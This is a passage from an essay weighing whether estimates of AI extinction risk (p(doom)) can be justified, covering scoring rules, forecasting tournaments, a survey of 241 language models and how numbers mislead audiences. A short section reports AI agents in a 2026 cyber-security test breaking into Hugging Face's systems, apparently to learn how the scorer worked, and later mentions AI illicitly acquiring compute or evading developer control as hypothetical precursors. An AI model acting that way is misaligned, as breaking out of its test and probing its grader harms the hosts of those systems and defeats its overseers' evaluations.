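This is true as arithmetic, but it assumes that the two theories predicted today's world equally well. Whether they did is a historical question, and the answer may differ for different parts of the dispute. Hickman suggests checking who keeps being surprised by the pace of AI progress, and trusting them less. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that a good record of predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones. So the evidence can already separate better from worse views about how quickly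 AI improves. It has much less bearing on whether a system far more capable than people would kill them, because nobody has observed such a system.

A theory can also fit the evidence too easily. Someone who revises their theory after every surprise will end up with one that matches everything so far but is longer and more complicated than the original. By the essay's own standard, the added complexity should lower its starting credence. The likelihood ratio between two views should be near 1 only if they gave the evidence similar probabilities before it arrived.

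### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. People who expect AI to escape human control can say they predicted this, since the agents went beyond their limits in pursuit of a goal.

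But someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still have predicted occasional break-ins, followed by public alarm and tighter controls. The incident is strong evidence against the view that agents would reliably stay inside their test environments. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because people on both sides could have given a break-in on this scale a similar probability. To draw a stronger conclusion, we would need forecasts that each side wrote down before July.

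In an invented example of such forecasts from Hickman's essay, a sceptic gives AI extinction a probability of one in a million, and a worried person gives it 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and the worried person sees an 80% chance. When the attack happens, the worried person's probability of extinction rises only to 10.2%, because they expected the attack. Hickman has the sceptic rise to one in a thousand, but the sceptic can reach at most one in 10,000, because learning that a 1% event has happened can multiply another probability by at most 100.

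An outsider who had trusted the two equally would learn much more from the attack than either of them would. The worried person gave it 80 times the probability that the sceptic did, so the outsider should now trust the worried person 80 times as much as the sceptic. The outsider's p(doom) would rise from about 5% to about 10%. This assumes that the worried person's views about cyberattacks and extinction come from the same understanding of AI. If they were right about the power grid for unrelated reasons, that isn't evidence about extinction.

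The essay that makes the non-canonical argument recommends that rival camps look for precursors, events that both agree must come before a catastrophe. Its example is an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources on its own. The camps also have to agree in advance that such an event would raise the risk, or they will draw opposite conclusions from it when it happens. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a related method, in which experts draw up simplified networks of forecasting questions whose answers would tell them the most about AI risk.

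### Asking 241 language models

If agreement between people would help to warrant a number, the agreement between AI systems might seem to help too. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

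Kauk doesn't treat the models' answers as independent judgments. They probably reflect the models' training data, which may include published polls of experts, and developers' choices in training the models to behave as intended. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The 241 answers may therefore be closer to summaries of the same sources than to the views of 241 experts. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about averaging human forecasts, which does not remove a bias that the forecasters share.

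The study also shows how easy it is to get a number. Kauk's prompt required a probability between 0 and 1, and about 97% of the replies were valid. If valid replies showed that a probability of AI extinction was warranted, the same method would warrant a probability of aliens landing by 2036. An elicited answer could at most count against the claim that no credence exists. These answers don't do even that, since Kauk cautions that a model's output is not a belief.

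Some results are consistent with the models doing more than averaging what people have written. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. But price is only a rough guide to capability, and expensive models may also differ in their training. Giving a model more time to reason barely changed its estimate, but the upper end of its stated range was 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at the medium one. If ordinary knowledge contained the facts needed to settle the question, we might expect more reasoning to narrow the range. The models are far from ideal reasoners, though, so this is only weak evidence that the facts aren't there.

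## Whether a forecasting record can support a rare-event estimate

A forecaster with no reference class and no model could still defend a p(doom) by pointing to a good record on questions that have already been resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in Normal Tech that such records have been invaluable in geopolitics, but they think nobody can measure skill at forecasting events as rare as extinction. Part of their case is a thought experiment about two forecasters that depends on how forecasts are scored.

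### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), the combined forecasts of superforecasters in Tetlock's tournaments averaged 0.146, compared with 0.195 for those of ordinary forecasters.

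The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. A 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not.

Both scores are "proper", meaning forecasters get the best average result by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90%.

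The scores treat small probabilities very differently:

| Forecast | Brier, event does not happen | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 | −13.8 |

If a rare event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores almost as well as one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance, and if it does happen, the first scores much better on the logarithmic score. A forecaster who had said zero would then score minus infinity, and no later forecasts could make up for it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster with only a rough range in mind should report the higher end of it, which would inflate published estimates.

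This objection is less damaging than it sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that a proper score gives people a reason to report the mean of their range. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The mean is about 1%, and reporting it gives them the best score on average, even though they think one in a million is much more likely to be right. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what we mean by a true belief. But for a single event, 1% is the credence that follows from the person's own views, and a bookmaker who shared those views would base the odds on it.

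### Forecasters F and G

In Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, answer different sets of questions. Both know the true probabilities of the events, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. F is better by construction, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would need to make around a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion for the Brier score. If a forecaster systematically overestimates tail risks, they write, "it is simply empirically undetectable".

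Their derivation starts from G's floor, *e*, which is 0.01 here. The two forecasters differ only on the fraction *e* of questions whose true probability is below the floor, and F's advantage on those questions is small. Averaged over all questions, it is of the order of *e*² for the logarithmic score and *e*³ for the Brier score. Each forecaster's score also varies with luck, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance at about 0.1 per question. Detecting F's advantage despite this variation takes of the order of 1/*e*⁴ questions with the logarithmic score, or 1/*e*⁶ with the Brier score.

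Nearly all of that luck comes from ordinary questions. The score on an event with a 40% chance depends heavily on whether the event happens. F and G have different luck because they answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would give identical forecasts on every question with a true probability above 1%, and the luck on those questions would cancel exactly when their scores are compared.

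Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case, and the following arithmetic is not from their essay or any other source. Take a question with a true probability *p* below the floor. If the event does not happen, F's logarithmic score beats G's by about *e* − *p*. If it does happen, F trails by ln(*e*/*p*). The event has probability *p*, so F's expected lead on the question is approximately

(*e* − *p*) − *p* ln(*e*/*p*)

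Adding this up over the values of *p* between 0 and *e* gives the average lead over all questions:

*e*²/2 − *e*²/4 = *e*²/4

The variance comes almost entirely from the rare occasions when one of these events happens. Adding up *p* ln²(*e*/*p*) over the same values also gives *e*²/4. After *N* questions, F therefore expects to lead by *Ne*²/4, with a standard deviation of √*N* × *e*/2. For a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected lead has to be about 1.645 standard deviations, so

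*N* ≈ (2 × 1.645 / *e*)² ≈ 10.8 / *e*²

With a floor of 1%, that is about 110,000 questions, of which about 1,100 have a true probability below 1%. For the Brier score, the average lead is *e*³/3 and its variance is *e*⁴/3, so the number of questions needed is 8.1/*e*², or about 80,000 at the same floor.

These figures are slightly too low because they assume that F's lead follows a bell curve. Only about five of the 1,100 rare events would happen, and each would reduce F's lead by a large and uneven amount. Treating the events as a Poisson process, the usual model for occasional independent events, raises the totals to about 140,000 questions for the logarithmic score and 100,000 for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million is still about 700 times larger, and their trillion is about ten million times larger.

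We could also ask F and G only the 1,400 or so questions about rare events. F's forecasts imply that about seven of the events will happen, and G's imply 14. We could then count how many happen to see whose forecasts were closer.

Larger errors are easier to detect. In Narayanan and Kapoor's other example, one forecaster gives AI extinction a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million. Suppose the first also gives 1% to each of 300 other, unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. If those forecasts were right, about three of the events should happen, and there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. Detecting a forecast of one in ten thousand when the truth is one in a million would take about 30,000 such questions. So overestimates of tail risks are detectable, but the number of questions needed grows in inverse proportion to the forecast probability.

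### Rare questions and long waits

Nobody has collected nearly this many such questions. Tetlock's best-known results come from tournaments sponsored between 2011 and 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that the organisers chose questions that experts thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of coming true. The tournaments included just over 400 questions in four years. At that rate, a tournament with only rare-event questions would take about 14 years to reach 1,400.

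The questions would also have to be nearly independent. Asking whether each of 50 countries will suffer a nuclear attack this year gives 50 questions, but a single war could determine many of the answers, so they provide much less information than 50 unrelated questions.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest having forecasters practice judging probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. A simulator can quickly generate thousands of rare events, which would solve the shortage of outcomes for scoring such forecasts. But doing well in the simulation would only show skill at forecasting the simulation. To know how closely it resembled the real world, we would need a tested model, which we lack for AI risk.

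Another difficulty is that nobody can score a forecast for 2100 today. Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, in which the organisers put accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. These predictions can be scored within days. Karger and colleagues argue that if teams cannot collude, and if careful thought leads people towards the truth, each team's best strategy is to work out the right answer and assume that the other team will do the same.

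The 2022 tournament used the method, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who best predicted other people's views tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Better judges may be less worried, or people near the middle of a group may just find it easier to guess where the middle is. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method assumes that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which they doubt when there is so little evidence to study. They also point out that the published medians from 2022 give any future team an obvious figure to copy.

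Even a long record on rare events might not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is excellent at calling elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record would not be a good reason to believe this. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, says that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to others, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes extending track-record methods to long-range questions as an open problem. Some skills could still transfer. Someone who has learned from hundreds of cases how rarely their "one in a hundred" hunches come true could use that knowledge to correct a p(doom), but only if their hunches about AI go wrong in the same way.

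### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament offered a partial test, because the same people made forecasts about both the near future and the year 2100. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares those answers with the 169 participants' forecasts. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

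| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by a wider margin. Superforecasters and AI experts had already underestimated AI performance on the MATH benchmark in an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

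The product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. This would be a strong likelihood ratio in the experts' favour if the four results were independent. They weren't, because general improvements in language models raised several scores at once, so the real ratio is much smaller. It still favours the experts, who also gave the higher median estimate of extinction from AI.

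The experts' record doesn't show that they are right about extinction, because the AI questions tested views about how fast AI would improve, which is only one part of the dispute. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups also made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

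Individual participants did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two very simple algorithms, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. This is a reason for caution about using such scores to judge p(doom). An algorithm that always predicts no change would also predict no extinction, and its record would stay excellent unless extinction occurred.

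The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks, including the risk from AI. None of the correlations was statistically significant. We therefore cannot use the records so far to choose between the more worried and less worried forecasters. Skill may still be relevant, since 38 questions measure it only roughly, and they covered carbon capture and bioweapons as well as AI. More of the questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

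Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They attribute this to people looking for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. But someone who expects disaster only from systems far more capable than today's would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, whether or not they were reasoning well.

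### Taleb's objection to scoring probabilities

The essayist and former options trader Nassim Taleb has a more basic objection, which would apply even to a forecaster with a perfect record. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) discuss pandemics, whose death tolls have "fat tails", meaning that a few enormous events account for most of the harm. They accept that people can forecast yes-or-no questions about such events and that the Brier score suits those questions. But they call superforecasting a "masquerade" and think the answers are useless for managing risk.

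Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the objection as a formula. Let *K* be a threshold, such as a million deaths, and let P(*x*) be the probability that the toll exceeds *x*. The expected deaths from events above the threshold are

*K* × P(*K*) + ∫ P(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* upwards

A forecaster who answers "will more than a million people die?" estimates the probability of passing a million deaths. The expected deaths from such events are a million times that probability, plus the deaths expected beyond the first million. Let P(*x*) be the probability that more than *x* people die. If P(*x*) falls in proportion to 1/*x*^1.1, the second amount is ten times the first, and if it falls in proportion to 1/*x* or more slowly, the second amount is infinite. Taleb and colleagues say that pandemics and wars belong to this last group. A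 forecaster could then be very good at estimating the probability of passing a million deaths and know almost nothing about the expected harm.

The fat-tail objection is much weaker against an extinction probability. Extinction kills everyone alive, so the toll cannot exceed that threshold, and the expected deaths from extinction equal its probability times the population. Counting future generations would also require a value for them, but that is a different problem from a fat tail. The objection has more force against an estimate of the probability that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity, because the toll could be up to ten times that threshold.

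In their reply to the 2020 paper, Tetlock and colleagues say their programme was designed to help intelligence analysts answer questions that would soon be resolved, not to measure the tails of distributions. On those questions their forecasters were more accurate, with average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information. They expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, but say nobody has tested where that happens.

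Tetlock and colleagues also argue that Taleb needs probabilities himself. He wants strict precautions against risks that could ruin everyone, but he concedes that some claims of risk are frivolous and limits the precautions to harms that multiply, as an infection does. They ask how implausible a disaster story has to be before even Taleb would ignore it. Without some judgment of probability, they say, anyone with a frightening story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb could answer that he sorts risks by how the harm spreads, not by how likely it is. But people disagree about whether an AI failure would spread like an infection, so applying his test to AI would still require a judgment.

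Tetlock and colleagues compare choosing precautions to setting an alarm. In their illustrative figures for questions in the 10–90% range, an alarm that catches 84% of real threats would also go off for 50% of false ones if superforecasters ran it, and for 67% if ordinary forecasters did. Better forecasting means fewer false alarms for the same level of caution, but policymakers still decide how cautious to be. The advantage shrinks as the alarm becomes more sensitive. To catch 99% of real threats, superforecasters would have to let it go off for 90% of false ones, and ordinary forecasters for 96%. Taleb wants a very sensitive alarm for threats to survival, which is where a good forecasting record helps least, even on these figures.

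The two sides also disagree about whether small improvements in a probability estimate matter. Taleb and colleagues ask what a general would do differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues ask what an American president would have done in late 2019 if the chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. Each example suits the side that chose it. Published estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI differ by far more than two percentage points, so Tetlock's example is closer to the AI case, provided that somebody can tell which estimate is right.

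Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to be as open about the results of his investment strategies as they had been about their forecasts. Taleb and his co-authors replied that a single trading record proves nothing, and that records can hide the risk of a rare disaster. They say the hedge funds with the best records were the most vulnerable in 2008.

### Kay and King's objection to the questions

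John Kay and Mervyn King object to the questions used in forecasting tournaments. *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty* (Chivers, 2020), an unfavourable review of their book by the science writer Tom Chivers, reports that they mention Tetlock's work only briefly. They say it deals with well-defined events, such as who will win an election in Bolivia, and leaves no room for something nobody has thought of. They think "I don't know" is the sensible answer to whether there will be another global financial crisis in the next ten years.

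Chivers replies that Tetlock's forecasters did leave room for outcomes they hadn't listed. Their forecast for Bolivia gave four named candidates between 16% and 31% each, and 3% to "someone else or another outcome". If 3% was too low, the record would eventually show it. To estimate the chance of a financial crisis, he would start with the two he counts in the past century, or about 20% per decade, and then adjust for current conditions.

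Chivers has the stronger argument about financial crises, because forecasters can count past crises and check their forecasts against future ones. A forecaster of AI extinction can also reserve some probability for unforeseen events. But Chivers's method starts from a count of past cases, which is zero for human extinction, and forecasters can't use later cases to learn whether they reserved too little, as they can with elections.

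## Whether stating a number misleads its audience

People who decline to give a p(doom) sometimes object that stating a number misleads whoever hears it. This objection is separate from doubts about the forecaster's record, and either can be valid without the other. Astronomers have a well-founded probability for a large asteroid impact, but a listener who treats anything below 1% as zero will still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Hinton says he has no method behind his 10%, but listeners can still learn from it that he is much more worried than someone who says one in a million.

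Critics have three worries about stating a number. First, it may suggest precision the forecaster doesn't have, as if someone who says 10% could tell a 10% risk from a 7% one. Second, people may trust it because they are used to better-founded probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in Normal Tech that most probabilities come from some sound method, so we trust a risk more when it has a number attached. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of an investment strategist who told CNBC that the chance of AI destroying humanity by mid-century was 50/50. It thinks the average viewer will take this as an estimate of the event's likelihood, when it only reports how the strategist feels. Third, the number may achieve nothing, because experts turn a vague fear into a percentage and policymakers then turn the percentage back into a vague fear.

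### Lina Khan's 15%

Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, who called herself a techno-optimist while chairing the US Federal Trade Commission. Her reason, that her p(doom) was only 15%, bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower, roughly 1 in 7,000, before calling anyone a techno-optimist. They think most people lack the training to use very large or very small numbers in decisions, and instead sort them into categories such as "insignificantly small".

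The story shows that two people can hear the same percentage and disagree about whether it is good news. It is weaker evidence that the number misled anyone, and it rests on one remark by one official. If Khan had only called herself an optimist, listeners would probably have assumed she saw little danger. Because she gave the figure, they learned she saw about a one-in-seven chance of disaster.

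Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts who only want to signal that they think the risk is serious can say so without a number. They disagree with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which gives no probability, but they admire its bluntness. They also suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way for people in AI safety to show commitment to the cause, though they offer no data on this. The Cosmos Institute complains that people treat p(doom) as rough shorthand or as an input to cost-benefit calculations, whichever is convenient at the time. It thinks they should either stop using the figure in calculations or hold it to the standards of a serious input. Listeners can't make that choice for them, because they often can't tell which use the speaker has in mind.

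### What rounding loses

If a forecaster's precision is false, rounding their numbers should not make them less accurate. Friedman, Baker, Tetlock and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions in the IARPA tournaments.

They calculated each group's Brier score, rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a broader category, and recalculated the score. The categories matched the ways American intelligence agencies express uncertainty. Phrases such as "we judge" indicate only that a claim is probably true, which leaves two categories. Low, moderate and high confidence make three, and a scale of expressions from "remote" to "almost certain" makes seven.

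If a forecaster says 2% and the event does not happen, their Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to the midpoint of one of seven equal categories changes it to 7% and raises the score to 0.005. With two categories, the forecast becomes 25% and the score rises to 0.06. The table shows the average increase in error across the tournament questions.

| Categories after rounding | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
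|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, with the unequal widths in the 2015 US guidelines | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their errors were very small to begin with. The typical loss was lower, with a median increase of 142% when two categories were used. For everyone else, seven categories kept nearly all the information in the original numbers.

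Barbara Mellers, another of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that "false precision" can be a real concern, but that in geopolitical forecasting, using too few categories discards information from the best forecasters. Friedman added that precision helped especially with very rare events. The detailed results support him only for superforecasters. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts in the lowest of the seven equal categories, from 0 to 14%, the superforecasters' average error rose by 86%. For forecasters as a whole, the average error rose by 3.4%, but the median change was a slight improvement. With the logarithmic score, rounding improved their forecasts on both the average and the median.

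This matters for p(doom) because many published estimates fall in the lowest category, "remote". In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, the median AI expert gave 3%, and the expert at the upper quartile gave 12%. Rounding all three to "remote" would hide a thirtyfold disagreement. It would barely change anyone's Brier score, but it could matter a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

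Forecasters in the study's tournament could draw finer distinctions than official language allows, even though the questions concerned complicated, one-off political events. An hour of training in probability helped them do so, as did working in a team, while education and numeracy made little difference. The complexity of AI is therefore not enough reason on its own to decline to give a probability.

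But the study cannot show that the difference between a 3% and a 12% chance of extinction is informative. On average, participants made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed, and no question ran for several years. A comparable test of estimates near 1% would also be difficult because few questions about rare events have been resolved.

### How people read words and numbers

Replacing a number with words can mislead an audience too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

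Official definitions of words like "unlikely" only help if readers know them. On a scale of seven equal categories, "unlikely" covers probabilities from 29% to 42%. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports that a 1990 review put the typical reading of the word at 16%. By that reading, someone who declines to give a probability but calls AI extinction "unlikely" may convey a risk five times as high as the median AI expert's estimate in 2022, and about 40 times as high as the median superforecaster's.

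Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser also ran experiments on whether numbers make a judgment seem more reliable than it is. They asked 208 national security officials and 1,458 online respondents to read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. They chose at random whether each person saw the risks in words or as percentages. Another 199 officials read only the hostage story. If numbers have this effect, people who saw percentages should have been more willing to act and less inclined to wait for more information.

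The opposite happened in two of the three groups. Online respondents who saw percentages supported the proposed actions 0.45 points less on a seven-point scale. Among the 199 officials, average support for the rescue fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among the 208 officials, support fell by only 0.10, which could easily be due to chance.

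These results count against the claim about borrowed authority, but there are two reasons to be careful with them. The hostage story warned every reader that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information, while a television viewer who hears "50/50" may get no such warning. The words and numbers may also have meant different things to readers. One version of the story said that civilian casualties were "unlikely", and the other gave a 35% chance, about twice what people typically take "unlikely" to mean. Some people may have supported the raid less because the numbers made it sound more dangerous. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser leave open whether the extra caution came from careful thought or from a dislike of basing decisions on numerical judgments.

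It is also hard to know what the same effect would mean for AI. The percentages in these stories described the prospects and risks of a particular action, while a p(doom) describes a danger. More caution about a proposed action would mean less AI if the action were releasing a powerful model, and more AI if it were banning one.

In the second experiment, the 208 officials and another group of 1,561 online respondents made the estimates themselves, answering 35 questions about world affairs with either percentages or one of seven phrases. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, and online respondents who used percentages had scores 11% worse. People who used percentages also gave more extreme answers. Among the officials, their answers were on average 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used phrases. The gap in Brier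 scores shrank to 6% and 4% when the researchers scored the phrases by how people typically read them, and there was no significant gap among the more accurate half of respondents.

Differences in preparation may explain why this result seems to contradict the rounding study, where numbers did better than broad categories. The tournament forecasters practised for months and found out how their forecasts had turned out, while the people in this experiment answered without preparation. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) studied judgments of uncertainty by 1,894 national security officials and found that even two minutes of training significantly improved them.

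Like the unprepared group, people who give a p(doom) have had no outcomes against which to correct their estimates. The experiment therefore gives some support to the suspicion that asking for a percentage produces overconfident answers. However, only five of the 35 questions asked for forecasts, and the other 30 were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014.

A speaker might give a range to avoid false precision. Neither experiment compared ranges with single numbers, so they don't show whether a range would make an audience trust the speaker less. But a range can also mislead. The rounding study notes that if every value in a range is equally likely, the expected value is the midpoint. A listener who hears "0.1% to 10%" may therefore take the estimate to be about 5%, even if the speaker was thinking in powers of ten and would have put the middle at 1%.

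### Probability and the confidence behind it

Friedman and the Harvard economist Richard Zeckhauser distinguish the probability that a claim is true from the analyst's confidence, meaning how sound a basis the analyst has for judging it. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The strategist on CNBC also said 50%, but he had a far weaker basis for it.

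Confidence in an estimate can be divided into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could disagree, and how much new information would change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think the evidence behind forecasts of human extinction from AI is weak and that reasonable people could disagree widely about them. It is harder to judge how much new information would change these forecasts. Participants in the 2022 tournament rarely changed their minds, but an event such as an AI system evading its developers' control for months might change many estimates at once.

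Official reports often fail to distinguish probability from confidence. A 2017 American intelligence assessment concluded that Vladimir Putin had interfered in the 2016 presidential election to help Donald Trump. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in this conclusion, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Friedman and colleagues point out that the report's language guide listed 14 terms for probability, but its main conclusions used none of them. A reader couldn't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the conclusion less likely or just had weaker evidence for it.

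The distinction can matter even when people agree about the probability. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials gave the impression that they had reliable intelligence about Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes, but they were relying on circumstantial evidence and questionable informants. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser suggest that if politicians had known this, they might have found it harder to justify a war, even if they still thought the weapons probably existed.

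Someone could therefore answer the complaint about borrowed authority by saying "about 10%, with very low confidence, because I have no past cases or tested model". The audience learns more from this than from the bare number or a refusal. It also gives a policymaker a reason to look for better evidence before taking an expensive step, unless waiting is dangerous.

### Ngo's Knightian norms

In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that people often talk past each other about AI risk because they follow different norms for reporting their beliefs. Some follow what he calls inside-view norms and report what their own model of the world implies, while others follow Knightian norms and first adjust for ways that model might be wrong or incomplete.

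Ngo uses Knight's name loosely, since he expects people to estimate the size of this adjustment. He thinks they can base the estimate on the kind of evidence they have, such as how long they have studied a subject and how many of their predictions have come true. One of his examples is closer to radical uncertainty. If someone 200 years ago had asked whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023, people would have considered the sciences they knew or could imagine, and very likely would not have thought of computer science.

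Ngo imagines a conversation in which one person gives AI catastrophe a 90% probability and the other replies that nobody could be so sure about something unprecedented. Both become frustrated, and they never discuss AI itself. He says his own debate with Yudkowsky kept going wrong in this way.

He suggests that people talk about their models instead of making direct claims about the world. The first speaker could have said, "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive." A listener might think this justifies a 10%, 50% or 90% credence in catastrophe, but could ask about the paths whichever number they chose. Someone who wants to give a number should label it, for example as "90% doom on my inside view", and say that they have allowed for less unknown error than most people would.

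Another option is to split the answer into X% true, Y% false and Z% unknown, much like belief, disbelief and ignorance in evidence theory. Ngo thinks this is probably the best way to state a credence under Knightian norms, but that in practice people add the unknown part to whichever side they think doesn't have the burden of proof. Suppose someone's answer is 30% doom, 20% survival and 50% unknown. They will report a p(doom) of 30% if they think the burden lies with those who predict doom, and 80% if they think it lies with those who predict safety. Ngo calls this unprincipled and gives it as one reason not to report credences on such questions at all.

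His evidence is his own experience of these arguments, not an experiment, and some of his advice could cause new misunderstandings. He prefers "we're probably all going to die" to "we're all going to die", because the first would still be accurate if the speaker allowed for more unknown error. But listeners may not understand a phrase as the speaker meant it, as the Bay of Pigs memo showed. A journalist could also quote the 90% and drop the label, as Scher's summary of the AI Impacts survey left out the definition of doom.

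One of several readers who objected thought that Ngo was treating a real disagreement as a miscommunication. This reader saw the economist Tyler Cowen's quarrel with Yudkowsky as being about whether Yudkowsky's way of reasoning suits a new technology at all, not whether he should have said "at least 10%" instead of "more than 90%". Ngo accepted that there are deep philosophical disagreements, but doubted that they matter much once people are discussing AI in detail.

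Others pointed out that doubting one's model need not make the future look safer. Suppose someone's model gives a 90% chance of doom, and they think there is an even chance the model is badly wrong. If, without the model, they would say 1%, their overall credence is about 45%. If they would say 50%, it is 70%. One reader said that being unable to predict basic facts about AI made them more pessimistic, because something they understood so poorly would be hard to control.

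Another reader wanted speakers to say when their models would fail, so that listeners would know what to argue about. The reply was that this misses the most important kind of ignorance, where a central idea, such as an AI "bootstrapping" itself to greater intelligence, may turn out to be meaningless.

The reader also objected that people who invoke Knight should give an argument of their own. For example, someone can show that even a superintelligent system could not predict a pinball's path beyond a certain number of bounces, and others can check the reasoning. But the reader thought it was invalid simply to declare that nobody can know what AI will do.

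One reader also defended appeals to unknown unknowns, arguing that because they apply equally to every hypothesis, they don't change how someone ranks hypotheses but do lower the confidence each deserves. That matters when a decision requires near-certainty, such as whether to start a world war. Another reader answered that a person who opposes AI regulation because the risk is so uncertain is still predicting that, for reasons nobody knows, AI will not kill everyone.

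## The Bayesian reply that refusal conceals a credence

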